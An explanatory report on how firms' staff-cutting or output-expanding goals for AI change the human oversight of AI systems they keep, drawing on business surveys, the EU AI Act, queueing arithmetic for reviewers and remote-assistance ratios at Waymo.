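# How firms' goals for AI change the human oversight they keep

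## What is human oversight of AI, and how do the two goals differ?

Human oversight of AI means that people understand what an AI system does and use that understanding to check, correct or stop it. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and software firms all depend on it to some degree, because AI systems make mistakes. A firm that adopts AI also has to decide how many people to employ alongside it. That decision affects oversight, because the people whose work the AI takes over are often the ones who would have noticed its errors.

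Suppose an insurer has forty clerks who decide 2,000 claims a week. It buys an AI system that reads each claim and proposes a payment or a refusal, which halves the time a clerk needs per claim. The insurer can keep handling 2,000 claims with only twenty clerks, or keep all forty and handle 4,000. Either way, each clerk handles a hundred claims a week. If the insurer cuts to twenty clerks, it loses half the people who can recognize a wrong refusal and has fewer to call on if the system starts to fail in some new way. If it keeps all forty, it retains their knowledge, but the system produces twice as many decisions and, at the same error rate, twice as many wrong ones.

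### Checking, overriding and understanding

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. The paper adds that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that something needs doing and has enough control to do it. Oversight in this sense depends on three abilities: checking the system, overriding it and understanding it.

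Checking means comparing the system's output with the case itself. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, an AI tool analyses head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist looks at the same scan and corrects the report if it is wrong for that patient.

To override a system's decision is to change, reverse or stop it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. It adds that some local managers discouraged or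 forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change them.

An overseer's lack of understanding is harder to see from outside than the lack of any other ability. Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which was automation but not AI in today's sense. It sometimes pushed the nose down when pilots did not expect it. Pilots had received little information about MCAS and inadequate training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. The EDPS counts this among the causes of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

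Even people with all three abilities may not use them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. Many passed the notices through without proper review because management's targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning a willingness to make the effort that the role demands. Many Robodebt reviewers lacked this willingness because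 their targets discouraged careful review. A firm can set such targets whether it wants fewer staff or more output.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act lists much the same abilities. Overseers of a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Even if the insurer's claims system counted as high-risk, the article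 would not determine whether twenty clerks are enough.

### Capacity, demand and the gap

To compare firms, one has to say how much oversight each gets and how much it needs. A useful vocabulary comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who wrote it for companies that use AI to carry out AI research. They say that an actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Their other three terms build on that:

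- **Oversight capacity** is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes expertise, and also the labour and monitoring tools available for exercising control.
- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the process needs.
- **The oversight gap** is oversight demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

That subtraction does not include capacity. Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation may have the people and tools for oversight and still forgo it, because it costs money or because nobody bothers. Suppose the insurer keeps its forty clerks and the AI system frees their afternoons. Those afternoons are capacity, but if a manager fills them with new claims, the clerks process more claims and do no more checking than before. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about researchers, who could use the hours that AI saves them for oversight but could also use them to make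 AI more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight.

The definitions apply beyond research to deployed systems in general, whether they write code, score loan applications or answer customers. The demand for oversight then depends on how many decisions the system makes, how often it is wrong and how much harm a wrong decision does. In an AI company, faster research can also make the next research decision more consequential. This feedback loop does not carry over as easily to other settings, and is absent in a claims department, for example.

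Chan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this vocabulary. People disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety, so there is no agreed level of demand for oversight, and the paper tracks changes in demand instead of its absolute size. One can often tell that the gap between demand and achieved oversight has widened, but not how wide it is, because nobody has a common unit for measuring both.

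If the insurer cuts clerks, it lowers its oversight capacity. If it doubles the claims, it raises the demand for oversight. Chan and colleagues list both effects among the ways automation could widen the gap between demand and capacity, since companies may employ fewer researchers who could do the checking, and automated researchers may produce more work for people to review. But they also list effects that would narrow the gap. AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, AI tools can take on part of the checking, and a more capable system may make fewer errors than people do. So neither choice necessarily leaves the insurer worse off. Twenty clerks with a reliable system and protected time for review could achieve more oversight, relative to what the system needs, than forty clerks with an unreliable one.

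Adding reviewers is also not always the right way to close a gap. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

### Two goals, often in the same firm

A firm has a staff-cutting goal when it says it will use AI to produce about the same output with fewer people. It has an output-expanding goal when it says it will use AI to produce more, or new things, with about the same number of people or more. Both definitions are based on what the firm says, which may differ from what it does.

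A firm can aim to cut staff without dismissing anyone. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. About two-thirds of that reduction would come from hiring fewer people, according to the NBER's summary of the results, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Our insurer could likewise get down to twenty clerks by not replacing those who leave, but it would then have fewer beginners learning to judge a claim.

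Many firms have both goals at once, and the usual business term "productivity" hides the difference, because output per worker rises if output grows or if the number of workers falls. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 financial executives in the United States why their firms invested in AI, on a scale from 0 (not a motivation) to 4 (an extremely important one). Improving production efficiency averaged 2.9, improving labour productivity 2.7, reaching or serving customers better 2.4, new or improved products 2.3, and cutting labour costs 2.0. They conclude that the near-term goal is to improve productivity, not to reduce the workforce. That goes a little further than the scores support. A 2 means a moderate motivation, firms with at least 500 employees gave cutting labour costs 2.3, and a score for labour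 productivity doesn't show how the firm means to raise it.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so the average forecast reflects the two goals almost equally. That average could combine some firms that only cut staff with others that only grow. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) has better evidence of mixed aims within single organisations. About 80% of its respondents said their organisations were pursuing efficiency gains from AI, an aim that is broader than cutting staff but overlaps with it. Among the 6% that McKinsey classes as high performers, which attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI, most were also pursuing growth or innovation.

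A firm can also keep both its staff and its output about the same. The insurer would keep its forty clerks and 2,000 claims, and could use the hours saved for reading refusals more carefully, training, or a less hurried day. In principle, this option is best for oversight, because capacity stays and the number of decisions does not grow. It is hard to find anyone who states it as a goal. The nine motives that Baslandze and colleagues report do not include closer checking, though "enhancing decision-making and management", at 2.7, might cover some of it. Steady staffing is a common outcome. Two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents reported little or no AI-related change in total employment over the past year, though that may only mean that AI had not yet changed much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over three years and 89% reported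 none on productivity, so most of those firms had few saved hours to reallocate.

### What to count

Five measures relate to how much oversight a firm keeps, and a firm can do well on one and badly on another. The EDPS checklist has a similar item for each.

| Measure | Nearest item in the EDPS checklist | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competent people | An up-to-date list of the skills each role requires | Competent people may be busy with other work |
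| Review time per decision | A maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight | Available time is not the same as time spent checking |
| Share of outputs reviewed | A fixed sampling rate for decision logs, for example 10% | A glance counts as much as a full audit |
| Overrides made | A record of every override, and a target or indicator for their frequency | A low figure fits a good system and also a passive reviewer |
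| Expertise kept | Regular tests of how operators decide without the system | A test of familiar cases may miss new kinds of failure |

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, its AI system for programming, show two measures of oversight moving in opposite directions as users gain experience: the share of actions they approve in advance falls, while the rate at which they intervene rises. The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users let the system run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9% of work steps, against 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let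 the system work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two rates do not settle it because they do not show how many errors each group missed.

Override rates are similarly hard to interpret. If the insurer's clerks reverse one refusal in a hundred, the system may be very good, the clerks may be agreeing with whatever they see, or a manager may have told them not to interfere, as in Poland. To tell these apart, someone has to know how many errors the system made. The EDPS checklist suggests planting artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and how fast operators respond. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track defects by the level of review each output received.

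Firms publish headcount more readily than any other figure, but it is a poor proxy for all five. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise incidentally, because a firm has to assign people to it, train them and give them time. Headcount does not measure any of this. The share of claims under review can fall sharply even if no one leaves, because the insurer lets the system settle small claims alone. How often clerks override the system depends on their authority. The loss of expertise depends on which twenty clerks leave, since a firm loses more expertise when its most experienced people go than when the same number of recent recruits do.

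Headcount can also be a misleading measure of oversight. Overseeing a single AI system may involve a clerk who corrects individual outputs, a developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer who can demand changes, and a firm might cut clerks while hiring developers. Chan and colleagues also note that staff numbers change with funding, the labour market and strategy, so a fall may have nothing to do with AI. Headcount does put an upper limit on the hours available for review, however well trained the staff are and whatever authority the firm gives them.

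## Do firms do with their staff what they say they will do with AI?

Firms that say they use AI to cut labour costs hire less and lay off more, on average, than other firms, according to a European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 firms. This finding is the main reason to take a firm's stated goal seriously. Most of the other evidence is weaker. A stated goal is not enough to classify a firm, because companies also blame AI for cuts that may have had other causes, cut jobs before the AI can do the work, and leave posts empty without announcing it.

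### How a statement can mislead

The best-known problem is "AI washing", a term *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses for leaders citing AI as the main reason for layoffs or hiring freezes when the real reasons are financial, such as overhiring during the pandemic or poor results. The paper found that jobs exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which is one reason to doubt such explanations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI does displace some other jobs. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Altman did not know the proportions.

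It is hard to prove AI washing at a named firm, because only the firm knows what it would have done without AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists large job cuts from the first quarter of 2026, including about 30,000 at Oracle, 11,000 at Dell and 4,000 at the payments company Block. Almost all the firms listed gave AI-related restructuring as the primary reason, but the totals don't show how much of the work AI took over. The incentive to mention AI is easier to document. The paper notes that shares in Allbirds, a shoe company, rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rebrand as "NewBird AI". Allbirds was not explaining a layoff, but firms that have to explain one to investors have a similar reason to mention AI.

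National totals have the same weakness. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than sixteen times the October figure, according to a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). For January to November, the AI total was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts. A few large announcements can produce such a monthly jump without any matching improvement in AI, and the count covers plans and stated reasons, not jobs that AI now does.

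Some firms cut jobs to pay for AI equipment. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. AI causes such cuts because it is expensive, whether or not it does any of the work of the people who leave. Meta expects to spend $115–135 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025, and Yu and colleagues put its first-quarter job cuts at just over 2,000. Meta may need the cash, but even if each job cost it $500,000 a year, those cuts would save only about $1 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the increase in investment.

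Other cuts rest on forecasts of how well automation will work. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, CFi.CN reports. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 95% of the discussions of AI and productivity on earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of productivity discussions that did not involve AI, according to CIO Dive. If the gains arrive late, a firm that has already cut staff may have to rehire, or leave the remaining staff to both do the work and check the system.

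Finally, a firm can talk about growth while it quietly stops hiring. This pattern is the hardest to document at a single company, because firms don't have to announce that they are leaving posts empty, so the evidence concerns groups of firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in a study updated in May 2026, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at these firms then fell sharply relative to firms that had not adopted it, and a count of announced layoffs would miss most of that change. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, cites a 2026 Yale Insights article for the broader claim that firms are relying more on turnover and hiring freezes than on dismissals.

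### Do cuts follow from AI that works?

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, found that organisations with higher returns on autonomous technology reported workforce reductions at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. In the third quarter of 2025 it surveyed 350 executives at organisations that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or had deployed AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions. If firms cut staff because AI had taken over the work, one would expect more cuts where AI was paying off.

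Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concluded that layoffs may create room in a budget but do not create returns. The survey supports a narrower claim, that you can't tell much about an organisation's returns from whether it cut staff. Gartner's announcement compares how many organisations made cuts, not the size of the cuts, and Poitevin told Angelo that they looked like a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts". If nearly all organisations made small cuts, the share that did so would be similar whether returns were good or bad. There is also no comparison group of organisations without the technology, some of which would presumably have cut staff too. Poitevin's advice to invest in people who can guide the systems may be sound, but the announcement gives no figures to support it, and Gartner sells advice on the subject.

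Yu and colleagues used a longer record. Their study (first published in July 2026 and revised in November) covers 510 firms that were in the S&P 500 index of large US companies at some point between 2016 and 2025. They took the passages about AI from each firm's 10-K, an annual report that by US law must not be materially misleading. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scored each firm's adoption in each year from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 21% of firms scored 4 or 5.

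The researchers compared each firm's headcount across years, allowing for trends common to all firms. Outside the technology sector, firms at levels 2 to 4 had about 2–6% fewer employees than at level 1, while firms at level 5 had about 20% more. Technology firms had more employees at every higher level, from about 7% more at level 2 to 36% more at level 5. Revenue per employee was not significantly associated with adoption.

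These results don't show that AI caused the hiring. Yu and colleagues call them correlations and suspect that large firms adopt AI earlier. But comparing a firm with itself removes any lasting difference in size, so it is more likely that firms adopt AI while they are growing. Only 19 firms outside technology had reached level 5, and the headcounts stop before the cuts of early 2026. A score of 4 also requires an expected financial result "such as cost savings or revenue contributions", so the scale puts a firm that wants fewer staff in the same category as one that wants more sales.

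### What official surveys find

Governments can ask firms that use AI directly whether it changed their staffing. The US Census Bureau added detailed AI questions to its regular business survey between November 2025 and early 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function and that two-thirds of users used it only to assist with tasks. Only 2% of firms had AI-related falls in employment.

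Gartner's 80% and the Census Bureau's 2% can both be true because they measure different things. Gartner surveyed companies with revenue of at least $1 billion and reported workforce reductions in general. The Census Bureau surveyed employers of every size, most of them small, about reductions due to AI. The Bureau's data also suggest that cuts accompany deeper use of AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in running it, were more likely to report employment decreases. Firms with broader use also tended to report better commercial performance. Broader use can therefore accompany both growth and staff cuts, possibly in the same firm.

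Earlier surveys likewise found that most adopters' staff numbers did not change. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that businesses adopting AI between 2020 and 2022 most often said their number of workers had stayed the same, and that increases were more common than decreases among the rest. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, analyses another Census survey, in which about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some workers' tasks with it, but only about 5% had seen employment change. The difference matters for oversight because people who stay can still check the system.

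The European Central Bank's survey is the most useful here because it includes firms' reasons for using AI. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 5,000 euro area firms, controlling for size, age, sector, country, turnover, profitability and other influences on hiring. Firms that used AI were no more or less likely to be adding staff than other firms, but those that made significant use of it were about 4% more likely to be hiring. The additional hiring came from firms using AI for research and innovation. Firms using AI to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more, but they made up only 15% of users.

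That is the clearest sign that a firm's stated goal for AI is linked to its staffing, but the evidence has limits. Each firm reported both its motive and its staffing, and an employer already shrinking may be more likely to say it wants lower labour costs. The positive result came mainly from small firms, with no clear effect at large ones. Only 7% of euro area businesses used AI intensively, Il Sole 24 Ore notes. The survey also covers the short term, while more than a quarter of German firms expect AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute survey that RTÉ reports.

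Employees and executives at similar firms can disagree about how AI will affect employment. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a small fall.

Firms' stated motives are a weaker guide to outcomes over longer periods. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the reasons that early US adopters gave in a 2019 Census survey, such as automating tasks or widening their range of products, with later changes in output and inputs. The two sometimes matched, but often there was no clear link. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, where the study originated, warns that the data are too coarse to isolate AI's effects. They describe whole industries, so the results of a firm that met its goal could be hidden by those of firms that did not.

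### Does the language on earnings calls predict employment?

Researchers have also tried to infer firms' goals from what executives tell investors. Aromí, Bonel and Llada, in *Technological change and labor outcomes*, collected more than 250,000 transcripts of earnings calls by 7,449 companies from 2005 to 2024. A language model rated passages about new technology and workers from 0 (replacing labour) to 10 (enhancing it). Employment and wages grew faster in industries with more talk of enhancing labour. Talk of replacing labour had no significant association with either.

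Taken at face value, growth language is a better guide than labour-saving language, but the method leaves room for doubt.

The ratings describe industries, not individual firms, and they cover robots and software of all kinds. They also cover the same years as the employment figures, so they do not show that the talk came before any change in employment. When the researchers checked 500 passages by hand, nearly half of those the model had flagged as being about labour were not.

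In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) counted a listed company as an adopter once its calls contained evidence of AI deployment in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not met that threshold. From late 2022, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their matches, while their revenue growth did not differ significantly. This looks more like slower hiring than mass layoffs, and it resembles the goal of cutting staff, whatever the executives called it. Rice and Guerrini caution that mentioning AI on a call is not the same as adopting it, and that matching cannot rule out the effects of a restructuring the firm had already planned.

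Spending records suggest the opposite. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked AI payments to workforce data for 21,559 US firms. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10% after adoption, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three authors work at Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data. Growing firms may also buy more of everything, including AI. The sample differs from Rice and Guerrini's listed companies, so both results could be right.

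### A rule for reading the cases

A change in headcount is the net result of opposing effects. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains that, in software, producing more raises the demand for labour, while higher productivity on existing tasks lowers the labour needed for a given output. If a firm's headcount stays steady, both effects may be absent, or both may be large and cancel out. To tell which, one has to record the firm's stated goal, its change in staff and its change in output separately.

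Suppose our insurer tells investors that AI will help it grow. Over the next year, six of its forty clerks leave and are not replaced, while the number of claims it handles rises from 2,000 to 2,600 a week. Its staff has fallen by 15% and its output has risen by 30%. A researcher who recorded only the insurer's stated goal would miss the loss of clerks. Recording only headcount would miss the 600 extra claims a week that somebody may need to check.

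| Staff | Output | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | About the same | Cut staff |
| Same or more | More | Expanded output |
| Fewer | More | Both |
| Same | Same | Neither, so any saved hours went elsewhere |
| Fewer | Less | Shrank, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI |

The staff figure should cover only the team whose work the AI does, including contractors and posts left empty. Output is best counted in units of work, such as claims or customer calls, because revenue also changes with prices. Both figures need to cover the same period. It also helps to know which tasks the AI took over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast, a labour-data company, want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes.

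Missing figures should not be replaced with estimates. Procter & Gamble's plan gives a goal and a staffing target for 2030, but the target is not yet an actual change in staff, and it does not specify how much the remaining employees will have to produce.

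## How does each goal change the time available for review?

A firm that cuts staff and a firm that expands output can end up with the same time to review each decision, because that time is total staff hours divided by the number of decisions.

Suppose a firm has 100 people who each work eight hours a day and together decide 1,000 cases a day, which gives them 48 minutes per case. The firm then adopts an AI system that raises output per person fivefold. The firm can handle the same 1,000 cases with 20 people, or keep all 100 and handle 5,000. Either way, it has 9.6 minutes of staff time per case. The table assumes that the AI makes an error in 2% of cases and that reviewers catch 70% of those errors.

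| | Before AI | Cuts staff | Expands output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Staff time per case | 48 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| AI errors a day | – | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that escape review | – | 6 | 30 |
| Cases the staff could decide without AI | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The share of cases with an uncaught error is 0.6% under both goals, but five times as many people get a wrong decision from the expanding firm. Whether that makes expansion worse depends on what would have happened to the additional 4,000 cases otherwise. If a competitor would have decided them with the same care, the total number of errors is the same. If nobody would have decided them, expansion adds 24 uncaught errors and 3,976 correct decisions a day.

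The expanding firm also keeps 100 people who know the work. If the AI system fails, they can go back to deciding 1,000 cases by hand, while the 20 people at the staff-cutting firm can decide 200. But each firm could then handle just 20% of its current volume, so the larger staff is a better reserve only if the expanding firm can drop or postpone its new business.

A larger volume can help reviewers spot a new fault sooner. Suppose the fault affects one case in 1,000, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty cases and recognise a pattern after catching three. The staff-cutting firm would recognise it in a little over four days and the expanding firm in less than one. About four people would be affected by then in either firm. This only works if the 100 reviewers tell each other what they find.

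Real firms rarely put the whole gain into one goal. If the example firm cut to only 50 people, or expanded to only 2,000 cases, it would have 24 minutes a case. The insurer from the previous section did some of both, going from 40 clerks to 34 while its weekly claims rose from 2,000 to 2,600. With a 40-hour week, its staff time fell from 48 minutes a claim to about 31.

These figures are upper limits, because staff must also fix the errors that reviewers miss. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in an office workflow, includes both review and expected rework in the human time that AI requires. If each missed error takes four hours to fix, rework takes up 15% of all working time at both firms and leaves about 8.2 minutes per case for review. Reviewers with 8 minutes may also catch fewer errors than reviewers with 48, but the arithmetic gives no reason to think this effect differs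 between the two goals.

### Why a larger group of reviewers responds faster

At many firms, the AI system escalates doubtful cases to people, who don't check every decision. An escalated case has to wait until a reviewer is free, and a large group of reviewers usually reaches it sooner than a small one, even when everyone is equally busy. The expanding firm, with more reviewers, therefore has an advantage that the average time per case doesn't measure.

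Erlang C, a formula for the probability that a new arrival has to wait, is the standard tool for calculating this, and call centres use it to plan staffing. If reviewers are busy 90% of the time, a group of 20 has enough work for 18 people on average, leaving two spare, and a group of 100 has enough for 90, leaving ten spare. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that random variation in the workload is roughly the square root of its average, which is about 4.2 people's work in the small group and 9.5 in the large one. Ordinary variation therefore often exceeds the small group's spare capacity, and less often the large group's.

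The Halfin-Whitt approximation turns this comparison into a probability. Let s be the number of reviewers and λ the average workload, measured in reviewers. The spare capacity, in units of random variation, is β = (s − λ) / √λ, and

P(wait) ≈ 1 / (1 + β × Φ(β) / φ(β)),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. With 20 reviewers, β is 0.47 and an escalated case has about a 53% chance of waiting. With 100 reviewers, β is 1.05 and the chance is about 20%. The exact Erlang C values are 55% and 22%. If an escalated case takes half an hour to resolve, the average wait is just over eight minutes in the small group and about 40 seconds in the large one.

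An eight-minute delay matters if the system's action soon becomes irreversible. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, says that if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, escalation is ineffective and the system must refuse the action by default. A claims department can usually tolerate the delay, but a bank about to release a suspicious payment may not be able to.

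The staff-cutting firm could recover most of this advantage by keeping 23 reviewers instead of 20 for the same workload. The chance of waiting would fall to about 19%, and the firm would still employ 77 fewer people than before.

Erlang C depends on strong assumptions. Cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and they join one queue that any reviewer can serve. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) adds that the model has only one type of case and that nobody gives up waiting. If the expanding firm divides its 100 reviewers into five separate teams of 20, or if they are too specialised to take each other's cases, each team is back to a 55% chance of delay. Reviewers may also get worse as a backlog grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model, assumes that human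 work is perfect and constant, and it leaves fatigue for further research.

The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail with AI, because one fault can affect every case at once. A bad software update that raises escalations by 20% increases the small group's workload from 18 people's work to 21.6 and the large group's from 90 to 108. Both groups are then overloaded, and after eight hours each has a backlog of about 38 minutes' work per reviewer. At 90% utilisation, any shared increase of more than 11% overloads both groups. The larger group copes better with random variation, which grows with the square root of volume, but loses this advantage when a large enough shock grows in proportion to volume.

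The AI's own earlier work can also increase escalations. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates programmers who supervise AI agents, and in its equations the agents escalate more often per completed item as flaws in the code accumulate. If a firm expands quickly, its escalations could therefore grow faster than its output.

Many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at once in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services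 and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Cars also blocked each other, so a late response to one could hold up others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

### How many AI systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can supervise:

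machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance. If an AI system can work for 45 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes five, one person can supervise ten systems, attending to one while the other nine run by themselves.

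In this example the supervisor is always busy. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, attribute the formula to Olsen and Wood and say it assumes that requests come one at a time, that the operator responds immediately, and that she always attends to the right machine. They conclude that these conditions cannot hold, so waiting time has to be included.

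*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured those waits in a simulation where each participant supervised four military drones. Participants took 82 seconds on average to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. Drones waited about 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator didn't notice that they needed help. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision software. The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the drones acted unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. The percentages are rough because the study had only twelve participants, three for each version of the software.

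In the example of ten systems, an average wait of four minutes would make each intervention effectively take nine minutes, and the limit would fall from ten systems to six.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the supervisor below 70% would limit her to seven of the ten systems. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that machines waited longer for attention when operators were busier. The 90% in the queueing example is therefore probably too high for demanding supervision, whichever goal the firm has. The workload of the control-room operator at BP's Texas City refinery before its 2005 explosion raises a similar concern.

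The number of machines one person can supervise varies by task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, but it also found tasks with no such plateau. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of fleet supervision, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Planning a new route took a pilot 51 seconds, and approving a take-off took 5. Dividing the interval by the intervention time gives about five drones per pilot if every intervention is a new route, and more than fifty if every one is a take-off.

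More recent robots need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a robot as it practised four manual tasks and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time. The paper warns that these are averages, and that any number of the robots might need help at the same moment.

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The workers answer requests from the cars but do not monitor them continuously. If all the vehicles were on the road and the workers were busy less than 70% of the time, each car could use about one minute of help an hour on average. Outsiders can't check whether the cars need more than that. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it asked, including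 Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

Waymo also aims to expand. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. At the February ratio, that fleet would need about 467 remote workers on duty. If Waymo kept the original 70 workers, each would cover about 286 cars, which would be safe only if the cars needed help much less often.

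The formula is less useful for office work. A stuck robot is easy to notice, but an AI system that wrongly refuses claims can continue for months without any visible drop in performance, so its supervisor doesn't know the neglect time.

### When automating gets cheaper faster than checking

So far both firms have tried to review their AI's work. A firm may instead decide that review isn't worth the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a model in which this becomes profitable for more and more tasks. It compares two costs:

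cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before errors show / expert's experience

A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its checking budget for that task. In this economic model, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the cost of automating by 90% but doesn't change the cost of verifying.

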